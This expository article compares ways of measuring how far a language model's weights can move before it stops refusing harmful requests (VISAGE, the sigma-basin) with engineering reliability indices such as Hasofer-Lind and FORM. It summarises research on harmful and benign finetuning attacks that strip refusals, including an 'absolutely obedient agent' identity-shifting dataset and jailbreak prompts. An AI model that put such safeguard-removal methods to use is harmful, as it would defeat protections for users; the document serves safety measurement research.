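# Safety margins in weight space: averaged safety scores and structural reliability indices compared

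## What is a safety margin in weight space, and what should it predict?

A safety margin in weight space measures how much a language model's weights can change before the model stops refusing harmful requests. Engineers have long computed similar margins for structures such as bridges and dams, as the distance between a structure's expected state and the state in which it fails. The idea is recent for language models, and researchers have not agreed on how to compute the margin.

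A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its behavior depends on its weights, the numbers it uses to turn a prompt into a probability for every possible next token. The open models that researchers usually test in this field have a few billion weights each. A model's weights, listed in order, are the coordinates of a point in weight space, which has one dimension per weight. Each point in this space is one complete setting of the model, and any change to the weights is a move from one point to another. Researchers usually measure the length of a move by Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

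Training is a sequence of such moves. At each step, an algorithm uses a batch of examples to move the weights in a direction that makes the desired responses more probable. Finetuning trains a working model further on a smaller dataset, usually to fit it to a particular job. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) write the finetuned weights as θ + Δθ, where θ is the starting point and Δθ is the update from finetuning. An epoch is one pass through the dataset.

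Full finetuning lets every weight change. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and adds an update to each chosen weight matrix. This update must be the product of two thin matrices, ΔW = BAᵀ. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a rank-16 LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. A LoRA run can therefore reach only a small part of weight space.

Developers finetune a model to refuse harmful requests by training it on examples of such requests paired with safe responses, or on pairs of responses in which one is marked as preferable. The refusals are often formulaic. When Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, gave 1,000 harmful instructions to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, half of the responses began with "I cannot provide information".

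### The safe set and the failure set

The standard measure of refusal is the attack success rate (ASR), the percentage of harmful test prompts that the model answers instead of refusing. A lower ASR indicates a safer model. Researchers compute it by giving the model a fixed list of harmful prompts and classifying each response. Some search the response for stock refusal phrases, which is fast, and others have a second language model grade it. Qi and colleagues use a strict variant called the harmfulness rate. They wrote 330 prompts covering 11 categories of prohibited use, had GPT-4 score each response from 1 to 5 for harm, and counted only the responses that scored 5.

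An ASR becomes a verdict once someone decides how much is too much. Rosati and colleagues (2024), in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, leave that choice to the defender, who sets a maximum acceptable level of harmfulness. One level they propose is that of the original safety-trained model before anyone attacks it. *Representation Noising* (2024), which proposes a defense, counts a harmful finetuning run as successful by the same test. The cutoff is the failure threshold, here written τ, and it splits weight space in two:

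- the safe set, all θ with ASR(θ) ≤ τ;
- the failure set, all θ with ASR(θ) > τ.

A released model that refuses reliably is a point in the safe set, and finetuning moves it to another point. A safety margin describes where the starting point is relative to the failure set.

The split between safe and failed weights depends on the prompts and the grader as well as on τ. In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) finetuned Llama-3.1-8B on medical data and tested it on several collections of harmful prompts. The finetuned model refused 79.5% of the prompts in HarmBench and 22.1% of those in AdvBench. With τ at 50%, the same weights count as safe on HarmBench and as failed on AdvBench. Any margin depends on these choices too, so two margins are comparable only if they use the same definition of failure.

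### Why the starting ASR is not enough

Qi and colleagues gave the best-known demonstration that a good safety score can be short-lived. In 2023 they finetuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo for five epochs on ten examples of harmful requests with compliant answers. Its harmfulness rate rose from 1.8% to 88.8%, for less than $0.20. The same ten examples raised the harmfulness rate of Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open model, from 0.3% to 50.0% in five training steps.

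Their second result was that fine-tuning can make a model more harmful even when the user has no bad intent. One epoch of fine-tuning on Alpaca, a widely used dataset of everyday instructions and answers, raised the harmfulness rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo from 5.5% to 31.8% and that of Llama-2-7b-Chat from 0.3% to 16.1%. GPT-3.5 has two starting values because the experiments used different system prompts, the standing instructions placed before a user's message. Dolly, another ordinary instruction dataset, raised the rates somewhat less, to 23.9% and 12.1%.

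These models are old, but the problem persists. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), Guo, Chen and colleagues found that full finetuning on 100 Alpaca examples raised the attack success rate of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 6.2% to 75.4%.

Their experiments also show that a model's margin can't be inferred from its starting ASR. Guo and colleagues gave some copies of the Llama model extra safety training before finetuning them on Alpaca. A copy trained on 256 additional safety examples started with an ASR of 0%, compared with 6.2% for the original model. After finetuning on the same 100 ordinary examples, its ASR was 85.7%, ten points higher than the original model's. Training on roughly 10,000 safety examples helped, but the ASR still reached 59.6%. The starting ASR shows whether the model is in the safe set, but not how far away the boundary is or in which direction.

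Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, examined four open models. All four had an attack success rate (ASR) of 2.5% or less on 520 harmful prompts, yet they lost their safety at different rates under finetuning.

### Ordinary finetuning and deliberate removal

Two kinds of finetuning can push a model into the failure set, and a margin that predicts the effects of one may predict the other poorly. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) separates them by intent. In accidental tampering, a developer adapts a model to a harmless application and weakens its safeguards as a side effect. In malicious tampering, someone with full access to the weights tries to make the model comply with harmful requests, using any method that works. Below, "ordinary finetuning" means accidental tampering.

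The training data alone does not always show which kind is under way. Qi and colleagues wrote ten conversations with no toxic content, in which the model assumed the identity of an absolutely obedient agent and carried out harmless instructions. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged none of them. After ten epochs on these conversations, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate rose from 0% to 87.3%.

The relevant safety margin depends on how the direction of movement in weight space is chosen. An attacker can try many datasets and training settings and keep whichever removes refusal fastest, so the margin against attack is roughly the length of the shortest route out of the safe set. An ordinary developer optimizes for something else, such as better answers about tax law, and leaves the safe set only if that training happens to cross the boundary. A model could have one very short route to failure that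 ordinary training almost never takes. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) draws the corresponding contrast between random directions in weight space, most of which leave a model's abilities intact over some distance, and the worst direction, along which a small step destroys them.

### Three units of finetuning tolerance

Finetuning tolerance is how much finetuning a model can undergo before its ASR crosses the failure threshold. "How much" can have at least three meanings.

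Tolerance can be measured in **training steps or examples**. Let θ₀ be the released weights and θₜ the weights after t steps. Tolerance is the smallest t at which ASR(θₜ) exceeds τ. Rosati and colleagues use this unit to define weak resistance, which a defense has if an attacker needs many steps to pass the threshold, ideally more than the attacker's budget allows. Research on defenses usually uses this unit too, and it has the advantage that it can be converted into a monetary cost.

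Its weakness is that the effect of a step depends on the training setup. Qi and colleagues found that larger learning rates (the learning rate scales the size of each step) and smaller batches generally did more damage to safety on the same Alpaca data. The training method mattered even more in Guo and colleagues' results. With τ at 20%, full finetuning exhausted the tolerance of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct within 100 Alpaca examples. With LoRA, the model's ASR was only 2.4% after 100 examples and 44.8% after 5,000, so the tolerance lay somewhere between those two counts.

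The choice of finetuning dataset can reverse the ranking of two models by ASR. After full finetuning on 100 Alpaca examples, ASR was 75.4% for the Llama model and 63.6% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. After 100 Dolly examples, it was 66.9% for Llama and 73.6% for Qwen. A tolerance measured in steps or examples is therefore a property of the model and the training recipe together.

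**Distance in weight space.** Here tolerance is the distance from the starting weights, ‖θₜ − θ₀‖, when the threshold is first crossed. This is the natural unit for a geometric margin, but it need not agree with the number of training steps. Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Anchor*, trained a model on harmful examples while keeping its weights within a Euclidean distance of 1 from the start. Between steps 60 and 600, the share of its responses that a moderation model classed as harmful rose from 8% to 73%, while the distance went from 0.90 to 0.88. The weights had moved around the starting point rather than farther from it. In the same experiments, ordinary task training moved the weights more than 2 units from the start.

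So a model can start to fail without moving any farther from its starting weights, and distance means little unless direction is also known. In the theoretical analysis of Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, safety depends sharply on a few directions in weight space and hardly at all on the rest, so two updates of equal length can reduce safety by very different amounts.

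**The share of finetuning jobs that leave the model safe.** In the third unit, tolerance is the fraction of a population of jobs that end with ASR ≤ τ. Each job is a combination of dataset, method and settings that people might run. This is probably the most useful of the three units for a company deciding which model to release or build on, since it is close to the probability that a customer's project leaves the model safe.

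The results of Seth and colleagues allow a small worked example. They ran one epoch of LoRA on ordinary data for 16 pairings of a model with a subject area, and measured the refusal rate averaged over seven collections of harmful prompts. In 15 of the 16 cases refusal fell. Two of their models went through all five subject areas. Subtracting each refusal rate from 100% gives the share of harmful prompts that the model did not refuse:

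| Finetuning data | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting model) | 19.7% | 21.9% |
| Mathematics | 22.5% | 27.5% |
| Code | 48.9% | 86.4% |
| General instructions (Dolly) | 59.6% | 66.1% |
| Medical | 43.5% | 37.6% |
| Legal | 48.1% | 57.8% |

With the failure threshold at 40%, the larger model survives one of the five jobs and the smaller model survives two. Raising the threshold to 50% reverses the ranking on the same measurements, because the larger model then survives four jobs and the smaller one still survives two. These counts could easily change, since each figure comes from a single run and two of the larger model's results are less than two points below the higher threshold. Five jobs are also a very small population.

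A better sample is hard to assemble. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) started from about 2,700 published derivatives of four small open models, filtered them by keyword and documentation quality, and hand-picked a few. The paper describes the resulting sample as biased toward publicly documented models. Fine-tuning jobs that companies run privately never appear in such a sample.

The units can rank two models differently even when the measurements are perfect. Suppose that model A fails once its weights have moved 1 unit, and that each training step moves them 0.01 units in a straight line, so A lasts 100 steps. Model B fails at 2 units, but the same data moves its weights 0.05 units per step, so B lasts 40 steps. B tolerates twice the distance that A does but less than half as many steps. If every job in the population stops after 30 steps, both models survive all of them and tie on the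 third unit. If most jobs run for 60 steps, A survives those jobs and B does not, so A does much better on that unit. A claim that a margin predicts finetuning tolerance therefore has to specify the unit and, for the third unit, the population as well.

### Two candidate measures

An averaged safety score is the mean safety of many copies of a model, each with randomly perturbed weights. The main example is VISAGE, which Peng and colleagues proposed. A reliability index, which structural engineers use, is the distance from a system's expected state to the nearest point of failure, measured in coordinates that put all sources of uncertainty on a common scale.

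In principle, one could compute either measure from the released weights before anyone finetunes them, and so use it as a forecast. The test for both is whether models with larger margins tolerate more finetuning of a stated kind, measured in a stated unit. No published study appears to have computed both measures on the same models, so a comparison has to rely on their mathematics and on partial evidence about each.

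## How does a neighborhood-averaged safety score work?

VISAGE (volumetric index for safety alignment guided by explanation) is the main averaged safety score. It samples perturbed copies of a model over a range of distances from its original weights. Peng and colleagues proposed it after noticing that random changes to a model's weights hardly affected its refusals until the changes reached a certain size, and then refusal disappeared almost at once.

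### Computing one score

The procedure has six steps:

1. Draw a random number from a normal distribution for every weight in the model. Together the numbers form a direction d in weight space.
2. Rescale d layer by layer, so that its part in each layer is as long as that layer's own list of weights.
3. Make 20 copies of the model by moving its weights along the rescaled direction, by multiples α between −0.5 and 0.5.
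4. Give each copy the first 80 of AdvBench's 520 harmful prompts, and compute its ASR by searching the responses for stock refusal phrases.
5. Subtract each ASR from 100 and average the results.
6. Repeat with two more random directions and average the three scores.

The second step matters because layers store their weights at different scales, and those scales can be arbitrary. In some pairs of adjacent layers, one can multiply the first layer's weights by ten and divide the second's by ten without changing any output. A push of fixed length would disturb the two versions differently, although they are the same model in practice. Peng and colleagues' remedy, which they call layer normalization (a component of neural networks has the same name), is to set

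d̂ᵢ = (dᵢ / ‖dᵢ‖) · ‖θᵢ‖

for each layer i, where ‖θᵢ‖ is the layer's norm, the Euclidean length of its list of weights. A copy at α = 0.1 has then moved every layer by 10% of that layer's norm. Since squared lengths add across layers, the whole model has also moved by 10% of its total norm.

The score itself is

VISAGE = E[S_max − S(α)], with α uniform on (−0.5, 0.5), subject to S < S_max.

Here E is the average, S(α) is the ASR of the copy at α, and S_max is the highest possible ASR, 100. A higher score means a safer model. Peng and colleagues stopped at α = 0.5 because the models they tried were completely broken when perturbed by more than half their norm.

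One direction takes 20 × 80 = 1,600 model responses, so a score averaged over three directions takes 4,800. Peng and colleagues chose three after a stability test on Llama-2-7B-chat, the only model for which they report this test. The average over three directions was already close to the average over eight. They also computed a two-dimensional version, which spreads the copies over a plane through the model spanned by two random directions. It needs 400 copies and 32,000 responses per plane. Both versions ranked their four main models in the same order, so they kept the one-dimensional version, which needs fewer responses.

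*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) changes the original VISAGE procedure by averaging over 100 directions and calibrating the range of α separately for each model. It uses the drop in VISAGE during finetuning as a measure of "alignment drift". Calibrating the range for each model is harmless when following one model over time, but it makes scores hard to compare between models. For example, suppose a model is perfectly safe out to α = 0.3 in either direction and fails completely beyond that. If every perturbed copy counts toward the average, the model scores 60 over the original range, 75 if the range stops at 0.4, and 100 if it stops at 0.3.

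### The safety basin

Peng and colleagues plotted ASR against α for Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Vicuna-7B-v1.5. In all four, ASR stayed at its starting level near the original weights and rose sharply farther out, which they compared to a step function. They named the flat region the safety basin. Its width and depth differed between models, and it was wider in the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2 than in the 7-billion-weight one. Vicuna's developers started from the pretrained Llama 2 weights, so the four models come from three separate pretraining runs.

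With 20 copies spread over the range, neighboring copies are about 0.05 apart, so the plots can show that the rise is fast but not how steep it is on a finer scale.

Other researchers have since formally defined the basin as a set by adding a cutoff. *AsFT* (2025) defines it as all the points on a bounded patch of a plane, spanned by two random directions, where ASR is at or below a threshold. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* defines it in the whole of weight space, as the region below the threshold that is connected to the aligned model. This is the part of the safe set that one can reach from the released weights without crossing the boundary. VISAGE has no cutoff, so a copy with an ASR of 45% contributes 55 to the average whether the failure threshold is 40% or 50%.

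The keyword search counts any response without a refusal phrase as a successful attack, even gibberish. To address this, Peng and colleagues replaced the search with Llama Guard 2, a classifier that labels responses as safe or unsafe, and tried a second set of harmful prompts. The basin appeared in every combination. They also checked whether the perturbed copies of Llama-2-7B-chat could still write coherently. Along one random direction, the text stayed fluent except beyond about 0.4. When asked for a tutorial on creating and spreading computer viruses, the copy at −0.25 began to write one, and the copy at 0.25 refused. At both ends of the range, the output was gibberish.

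A model can lose refusal before it loses language. But most copies in the outer fifth of the range, from 0.4 to 0.5 on each side, would be useless to an attacker. A copy that produces nonsense can have the same ASR as one that writes malware instructions, and the two then count equally in VISAGE.

Capability behaved differently in their experiments. They perturbed Llama-2-7B-chat along one random direction and tested it on the abstract algebra, US history and US foreign policy sections of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The scores changed gradually, with no sudden drop at the edge of a basin, and the foreign policy score was slightly higher at α = 0.15 than at the original weights. Peng and colleagues concluded that the basin shape is unique to safety. Chen and colleagues disagree and attribute the difference to the choice of metric. When they graded whole generated answers as right or wrong,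 they also found basins for mathematics, coding and general knowledge.

### Do completely failed copies count?

The condition S < S_max at the end of the formula could change what the score measures, and it can be read in two ways.

The earlier model, with an ASR of 0 out to 0.3 and 100 beyond, scores 60 or 100 depending on the reading. One reading keeps every copy in the average. Copies with an ASR of 100 then contribute a margin of zero, and safe copies make up 60% of the range, so the score is 60. The other reading drops every copy whose ASR has reached the maximum, which leaves only the safe copies and gives a score of 100.

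The score combines depth (how safe the copies in the basin are) with width (how much of the range the basin covers) when it averages over every copy. If the average leaves out failed copies, width barely matters. A model that is perfectly safe out to 0.05 and fails completely beyond it would then score 100, the same as a model whose basin is six times as wide, so the score could not measure distance to failure.

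Dropping failed copies would also make the score erratic. If 12 of the 20 copies have an ASR of 0 and the other 8 answer all 80 prompts, those 8 are dropped and the score is 100. If each of the 8 happens to produce one refusal phrase, its ASR is 98.75 and it returns to the average. The score then falls to 60.5, even though the model has become very slightly safer.

Peng and colleagues have published code that computes the score, in a repository named llm-landscape, but they don't explain in its README or in their paper how they treat the failed copies. The paper does contain two hints that these copies are left out. One is in the wording, where they describe VISAGE as an average depth within the basin and list width among the metrics that others might develop.

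The other hint comes from comparing the two versions of the score. Peng and colleagues report these values:

| Model | One-dimensional | Two-dimensional | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 90.40 | 77.83 | 0.86 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 85.32 | 73.26 | 0.86 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 82.04 | 68.87 | 0.84 |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 77.37 | 64.45 | 0.83 |

Suppose that all random directions behave alike, that safety only declines with distance, and that the models have failed completely beyond 0.5. The basin in the plane is then a disc that fills at most π/4, or 79%, of the square around it, so no ratio could exceed 0.79 if every copy counted. All four ratios exceed that limit, which suggests that some copies aren't counted, but doesn't prove it because the assumptions are only approximately true. It would be best to check this in the code before using VISAGE as a margin, and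 to report the width of the basin separately.

Peng and colleagues' table comparing finetuned models lists a score of 73.26 for Vicuna-7B-v1.5 instead of 77.37. This is probably a copying error, since 73.26 is also the two-dimensional score of Llama 2.

### The same weights with a different system prompt

A VISAGE score describes a model together with its system prompt. Peng and colleagues recomputed the score for six models with the default system prompt, no system prompt, a role-play prompt that casts the model as an "Absolutely Obedient Agent", and Llama 2's default prompt, which tells the model to avoid harmful content.

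| Model | None | Default | Llama 2's prompt | Role-play |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 80.68 | 85.32 | 85.32 | 86.56 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 81.10 | no default | 90.40 | 78.40 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 20.78 | 74.11 | 85.66 | 52.65 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 64.90 | 82.04 | 73.69 | 75.54 |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.3 | 56.13 | 82.03 | 80.18 | 77.13 |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 73.56 | 77.37 | 81.62 | 81.61 |

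Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1's score drops 53 points without the system prompt, even though its weights are unchanged. Anyone who downloads an open model can delete the system prompt, so the column without one is arguably the one to look at for these models.

The prompt can also change which of two models looks safer. With their own default prompts, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 scores higher than Vicuna-7B-v1.5. Vicuna scores almost 9 points higher than Mistral without a prompt, and almost 8 points higher when both use the Llama 2 prompt. Llama 3's first place also depends on the Llama 2 prompt, which Peng and colleagues gave it. They write that this prompt improves safety in every model, which is true compared with no prompt, but Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Vicuna-7B-v1.3 both score lower with it than with their own defaults.

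Some of these gaps are small for a score built from only 60 copies, 20 in each of three directions. If the score averages all of them, a single copy that goes from an ASR of 0 to 100 lowers it by 1.7 points. Two such changes would equal the 3.3-point gap between Llama 2 and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2.

The choice of harmful prompts can even invert the basin, making the original model less safe than some of its perturbed copies. Peng and colleagues tested jailbreak prompts that attackers had crafted to get past a particular model's refusals. Four of six worked on the original Llama-2-7B-chat, an ASR of 67%, but some slightly perturbed copies resisted them much better. The attackers had tuned these prompts to one exact set of weights, so small random changes to the weights could make the prompts less effective. A VISAGE score computed on such prompts would mostly reflect how fragile the attacks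 are.

### The sigma-basin

Chen and colleagues built on the safety basin but replaced the movement along a line with noise on all the weights at once. They use a benchmark score S between 0 and 1. For safety, S is the share of AdvBench prompts that the model handles safely, so a higher S is safer, the reverse of ASR. A model has a sigma-basin if

S(θ) − E[S(θ + ε)] ≤ κ, with ε drawn from N(0, σ²I).

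A model meets the requirement if its benchmark score, averaged over many draws of independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every weight, is at most κ below its original score. Both σ and κ are choices, and a larger σ or a smaller κ makes the requirement harder to meet.

Models whose noisy copies fail in very different ways can have the same average safety score. With κ = 0.1, a model has a sigma-basin if every noisy copy answers an extra tenth of the harmful prompts, and also if one copy in ten loses its safety entirely. Chen and colleagues therefore also use a strict version, which counts the share of random directions that leave the score exactly unchanged.

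Nobody can test every direction, so the share that leaves safety unchanged has to be estimated from a random sample. The Clopper-Pearson method puts limits on that share. Let p be the true share, and suppose that x of n random directions left safety unchanged. A very low p would make x or more successes unlikely, and the lower limit is the value of p at which that probability is exactly 0.5%. The upper limit allows another 0.5%, which leaves 99% confidence that the true share lies between the two. The method uses the binomial distribution directly, so it remains valid when the share is close to 0 or 1, where the usual normal approximation is poor.

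If a share p of all directions is safe, the probability that n random directions all pass is pⁿ. When all n pass, the lower bound on p is the value that solves pⁿ = 0.005. This bound is 0.8995 for 50 passes out of 50 and 0.901 for 51 out of 51. So 51 random directions without a failure are enough to claim, with 99% confidence, that more than 90% of all directions are safe at that distance. Chen and colleagues set the sample size at 100,000, which makes the bound tight enough that an observed share of 90.3% would support the same claim.

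In tests of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on AdvBench, more than 90% of directions left the safety score unchanged at σ = 0.01, and more than 65% did at σ = 0.02.

These values of σ are hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. In a table of raw scores along one random direction, the same model's safety score stays at its maximum only up to noise of 0.001 per weight, and its coding score reaches zero at 0.006. Noise of 0.01 seems unlikely to usually leave refusals perfectly intact in a model that can no longer write a working program. Elsewhere Chen and colleagues put the model's safety basin at σ = 0.003, with an average score of at least 0.9, and in one place they write 0.03. The 0.01 may well be ten times too large. Such an error would change any margin calculated from the basin's width, though the basin would still exist.

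### Sampling along a ray and sampling on a shell

The two procedures look alike, since both perturb the weights at random and average the outcome. They differ in which distances they cover.

Gaussian noise added to billions of weights has an almost fixed length of about σ√d, where σ is the noise's standard deviation and d is the number of weights. Qwen2.5-7B has roughly 7 billion weights, so noise with σ = 0.003 moves it about 251 units, which matches the basin size that Chen and colleagues list. This distance typically varies by about one part in 100,000, so the noisy copies all lie on a thin shell around the original model. A test at one σ therefore measures safety at only one distance, and finding the edge of the basin requires tests at several values of σ.

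VISAGE spreads its copies evenly over distance instead. Let A(r) be the average of 100 − ASR over random directions at relative distance r from the original weights. If every copy counts, then

VISAGE = 2 ∫ A(r) dr, with r running from 0 to 0.5.

The sigma-basin condition compares A(0) with the value of A at a single distance, apart from a difference in how noise is applied to the layers. VISAGE averages the whole curve into one number, which is convenient for ranking models but doesn't show where the drop occurs. A model that has an ASR of 40% across the entire range scores 60, the same as the model that is perfectly safe out to 0.3.

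VISAGE spaces its samples evenly along a ray, which gives the region near the original weights far more influence than its share of the volume. The score is therefore not a volume, despite its name. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* describes it as quantifying the volume of the basin, which would be a fair approximation in two or three dimensions. In 7 billion dimensions, practically all the volume of a ball lies at its outer surface. Sampling the ball evenly by volume, out to half the model's norm, would put nearly every copy at α = 0.5, where the models are broken, and every model would score close to zero.

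Another difference is that VISAGE scales the noise to each layer, while Chen and colleagues use the same σ for every layer. Noise of 0.003 corresponds to α = 0.15 in a layer whose weights have a typical size of 0.02, and to α = 0.3 in a layer whose weights are half as large. A model with a few layers of very small weights could therefore look fragile under uniform noise and sturdy under VISAGE.

Both groups report that different random directions give nearly the same curve, so three directions can be enough for a stable average. But this shows only that typical directions agree. Even if all 100,000 draws in a Clopper-Pearson test left safety unchanged, the bound would still allow about 5 in every 100,000 directions to fail, and in a space with billions of dimensions, that could include a great many directions that break the model.

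## How do structural engineers measure distance to failure?

Structural engineers have to design against failures so rare that a modest random sample would probably contain none. Around 1970 they began using reliability indices to rate the safety of their designs.

The basic problem has two uncertain quantities. The resistance R is the load that a structural part can carry, and S is the load that it will have to carry. Engineers describe failure with a limit state function g, which is positive where the part is safe, negative where it has failed and zero on the boundary between the two. Here

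g = R − S,

and the failure probability is p_f = P(g ≤ 0). If R and S are independent, one can find p_f by taking each possible load s, multiplying its probability density by the probability that the resistance is below s, and integrating over all s. With dozens of uncertain quantities the integral has dozens of dimensions, and engineers in the 1960s had no practical way to compute it.

### Cornell's index

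The University of British Columbia's *Slides on The Basic Reliability Problem* (2024) credit C. A. Cornell with a shortcut, published in 1969. Cornell's index is the mean of g divided by its standard deviation, or the number of standard deviations between the expected state and failure. For independent R and S it equals

(μ_R − μ_S) / √(σ_R² + σ_S²).

Suppose the resistance has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and the load has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. Then g has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of √(2.25 + 4) = 2.5, so the index is 2.4. If R and S are normally distributed, so is g, and the failure probability is Φ(−2.4), or about 0.008, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

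The index requires only means, standard deviations and correlations. But if g is nonlinear, those numbers don't determine its mean and standard deviation, so engineers replaced g with a linear approximation at the mean values of the inputs. The value of the index then depended on how they wrote g.

For positive R and S, the load exceeds the resistance exactly when ln(R/S) is negative, so ln(R/S) is an equally good limit state function. Its value at the means is ln(10/4) = 0.916. Its linear approximation has a standard deviation of √((1.5/10)² + (2/4)²) = 0.522, which makes the index 1.76 instead of 2.4. Two other ways of writing the same condition give two more answers:

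| Limit state function | Index, linearized at the means | Φ(−index) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R − S | 2.40 | 0.008 |
| ln(R/S) | 1.76 | 0.040 |
| 1 − S/R | 2.87 | 0.002 |
| (R − S)³ | 0.80 | 0.212 |

The same part under the same load appears to have a failure probability of anywhere from 0.2% to 21%.

The cube comes from Ditlevsen and Madsen's textbook *Structural Reliability Methods* (2005). Cubing g always divides the linearized index by three, however small the standard deviations are, so more precise inputs would not fix the problem. There is also no simple rule for correcting it. In *Invariance Problem*, Haukaas (2024) calculated indices of 1.155, 0.920 and 1.134 for the first three forms with a correlated resistance and load. There, 1 − S/R gives a slightly lower index than R − S, but in the table above it gives a higher one.

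Ditlevsen and Madsen write that early users could tolerate this because they mostly compared similar structures using a single formula. It became a serious obstacle once engineers wanted to compare different kinds of structures.

### Measuring to the boundary itself

Engineers adopted the solution that Hasofer and Lind proposed in *Exact and Invariant Second-Moment Code Format* (1974). They redefined the index to measure the distance between the means and the boundary instead of the behavior of g at the means.

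A distance needs a common scale. For the example, let

u_R = (R − 10)/1.5 and u_S = (S − 4)/2.

In these coordinates the expected state is the origin, and one unit in either direction is one standard deviation. The failure boundary R = S becomes the straight line 6 + 1.5u_R − 2u_S = 0. The point on this line nearest the origin is (−1.44, 1.92), where the resistance and the load both equal 7.84. This nearest failure point is the design point, and its distance from the origin is the reliability index β. In general,

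β = min ‖u‖ over all u with G(u) = 0,

where G is g rewritten in the new coordinates. Here β is √(1.44² + 1.92²) = 2.4.

This definition depends only on where G equals zero. All four functions in the table are zero on the line R = S, so all four give β = 2.4. Cornell's index gives the same value for R − S because R − S is linear, and the two definitions agree for linear functions.

The design point also shows how the part would probably fail, with a resistance 1.44 standard deviations below its mean and a load 1.92 standard deviations above its mean. The load accounts for 64% of the squared distance (1.92² out of 2.4²), so an engineer who wanted to reduce the uncertainty would start with the load. If the expected state is in the failure set, engineers give β a minus sign.

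### The first-order reliability method

Means and standard deviations alone don't determine a failure probability. The first-order reliability method (FORM) extends Hasofer and Lind's index to inputs with known probability distributions. It transforms the inputs, searches for the design point, and converts β into a probability.

The transformation takes the inputs to standard normal space, in which they are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. If the original inputs X₁, …, Xₙ are independent, each converts separately:

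uᵢ = Φ⁻¹(Fᵢ(xᵢ)),

where Fᵢ is the distribution function of Xᵢ. A load at the 99th percentile of its own distribution moves to the 99th percentile of the standard normal, which is 2.33.

The choice of distribution affects β and the failure probability even if the means and standard deviations stay fixed. A normal load with mean 4 and standard deviation 2 would take negative values 2.3% of the time. A lognormal variable, whose logarithm is normal, is always positive and has a longer upper tail. If R and S are both lognormal with the same means and standard deviations as before, β falls from 2.40 to 2.05 and the failure probability rises from 0.008 to 0.020.

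Inputs that depend on one another need a more elaborate transformation. The Rosenblatt transformation converts them one at a time, each given the values of those before it:

Φ(u₁) = F₁(x₁), Φ(u₂) = F₂(x₂ | x₁), Φ(u₃) = F₃(x₃ | x₁, x₂), and so on.

The Rosenblatt transformation is exact, but it requires the complete joint distribution, which engineers rarely have. The Nataf transformation needs only each input's own distribution and the correlations between inputs. It converts each input separately to a standard normal variable, then assumes that the converted variables are jointly normal. The user chooses correlations for the converted variables that reproduce the known correlations of the inputs, and a linear change of coordinates then removes the chosen correlations. The assumption of joint normality fills in for missing information, and other joint distributions could fit the same data.

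### Searching for the design point

The standard search algorithm carries the names of Hasofer, Lind, Rackwitz and Fiessler, or HL-RF for short. From the current point uₖ it moves to

uₖ₊₁ = [(∇G(uₖ) · uₖ − G(uₖ)) / ‖∇G(uₖ)‖²] ∇G(uₖ),

where ∇G is the gradient, the list of G's slopes in each coordinate. At every step the algorithm replaces G with its linear approximation at uₖ and jumps to the point nearest the origin at which that approximation equals zero.

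In the running example, this search corrects the earlier flaw. R and S are again normal, the limit state function is ln(R/S), and the search starts at the origin. The first step lands 1.76 from the origin, which is the misleading index from the table, because linearizing at the means is the same as stopping the search after one step. The second step lands 2.42 from the origin and the third 2.40.

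Song's lecture notes, *Topics in Structural Reliability*, give two tests for when to stop the search. G must be close to zero compared with its starting value, and the line from the origin to the current point must be parallel to the gradient of G. A point that passes both tests may still be only a local minimum, so a careful engineer repeats the search from several starting points.

The search can also fail to converge. Roudak, Karamloo and Shayanfar (2022), in *An Iterative Two-step Lagrangian-based Method for Evaluation of Structural Reliability Index*, ran HL-RF on nine strongly nonlinear problems, and it converged on none. In some cases it jumped back and forth between two points. The researchers used these problems to demonstrate a replacement, so the failure rate is weak evidence of how often HL-RF fails in ordinary use.

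A common remedy is to take shorter steps. In one of Song's examples, a full HL-RF step would move the search away from the boundary, raising G from 7.87 to 12.68, while half the step would lower G to 7.42.

When the search works, it takes very little compute. *Programming Geotechnical Reliability Algorithms using Generative AI* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies FORM to a nonlinear problem with two correlated inputs. FORM gave a failure probability of 0.00307 after six iterations. Monte Carlo simulation, which draws random inputs and counts the failures, gave 0.00287 after 10 million samples.

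### From distance to probability

FORM's estimate of the failure probability is

p_f ≈ Φ(−β).

Engineers estimate the failure probability by replacing the boundary with a flat plane that touches it at the design point. Only movement perpendicular to the plane can cross it, and in standard normal space the movement along any one direction is a standard normal variable. The probability that this variable exceeds β is Φ(−β). The failure probability is 0.023 for a β of 2, 0.0013 for a β of 3 and 0.00003 for a β of 4.

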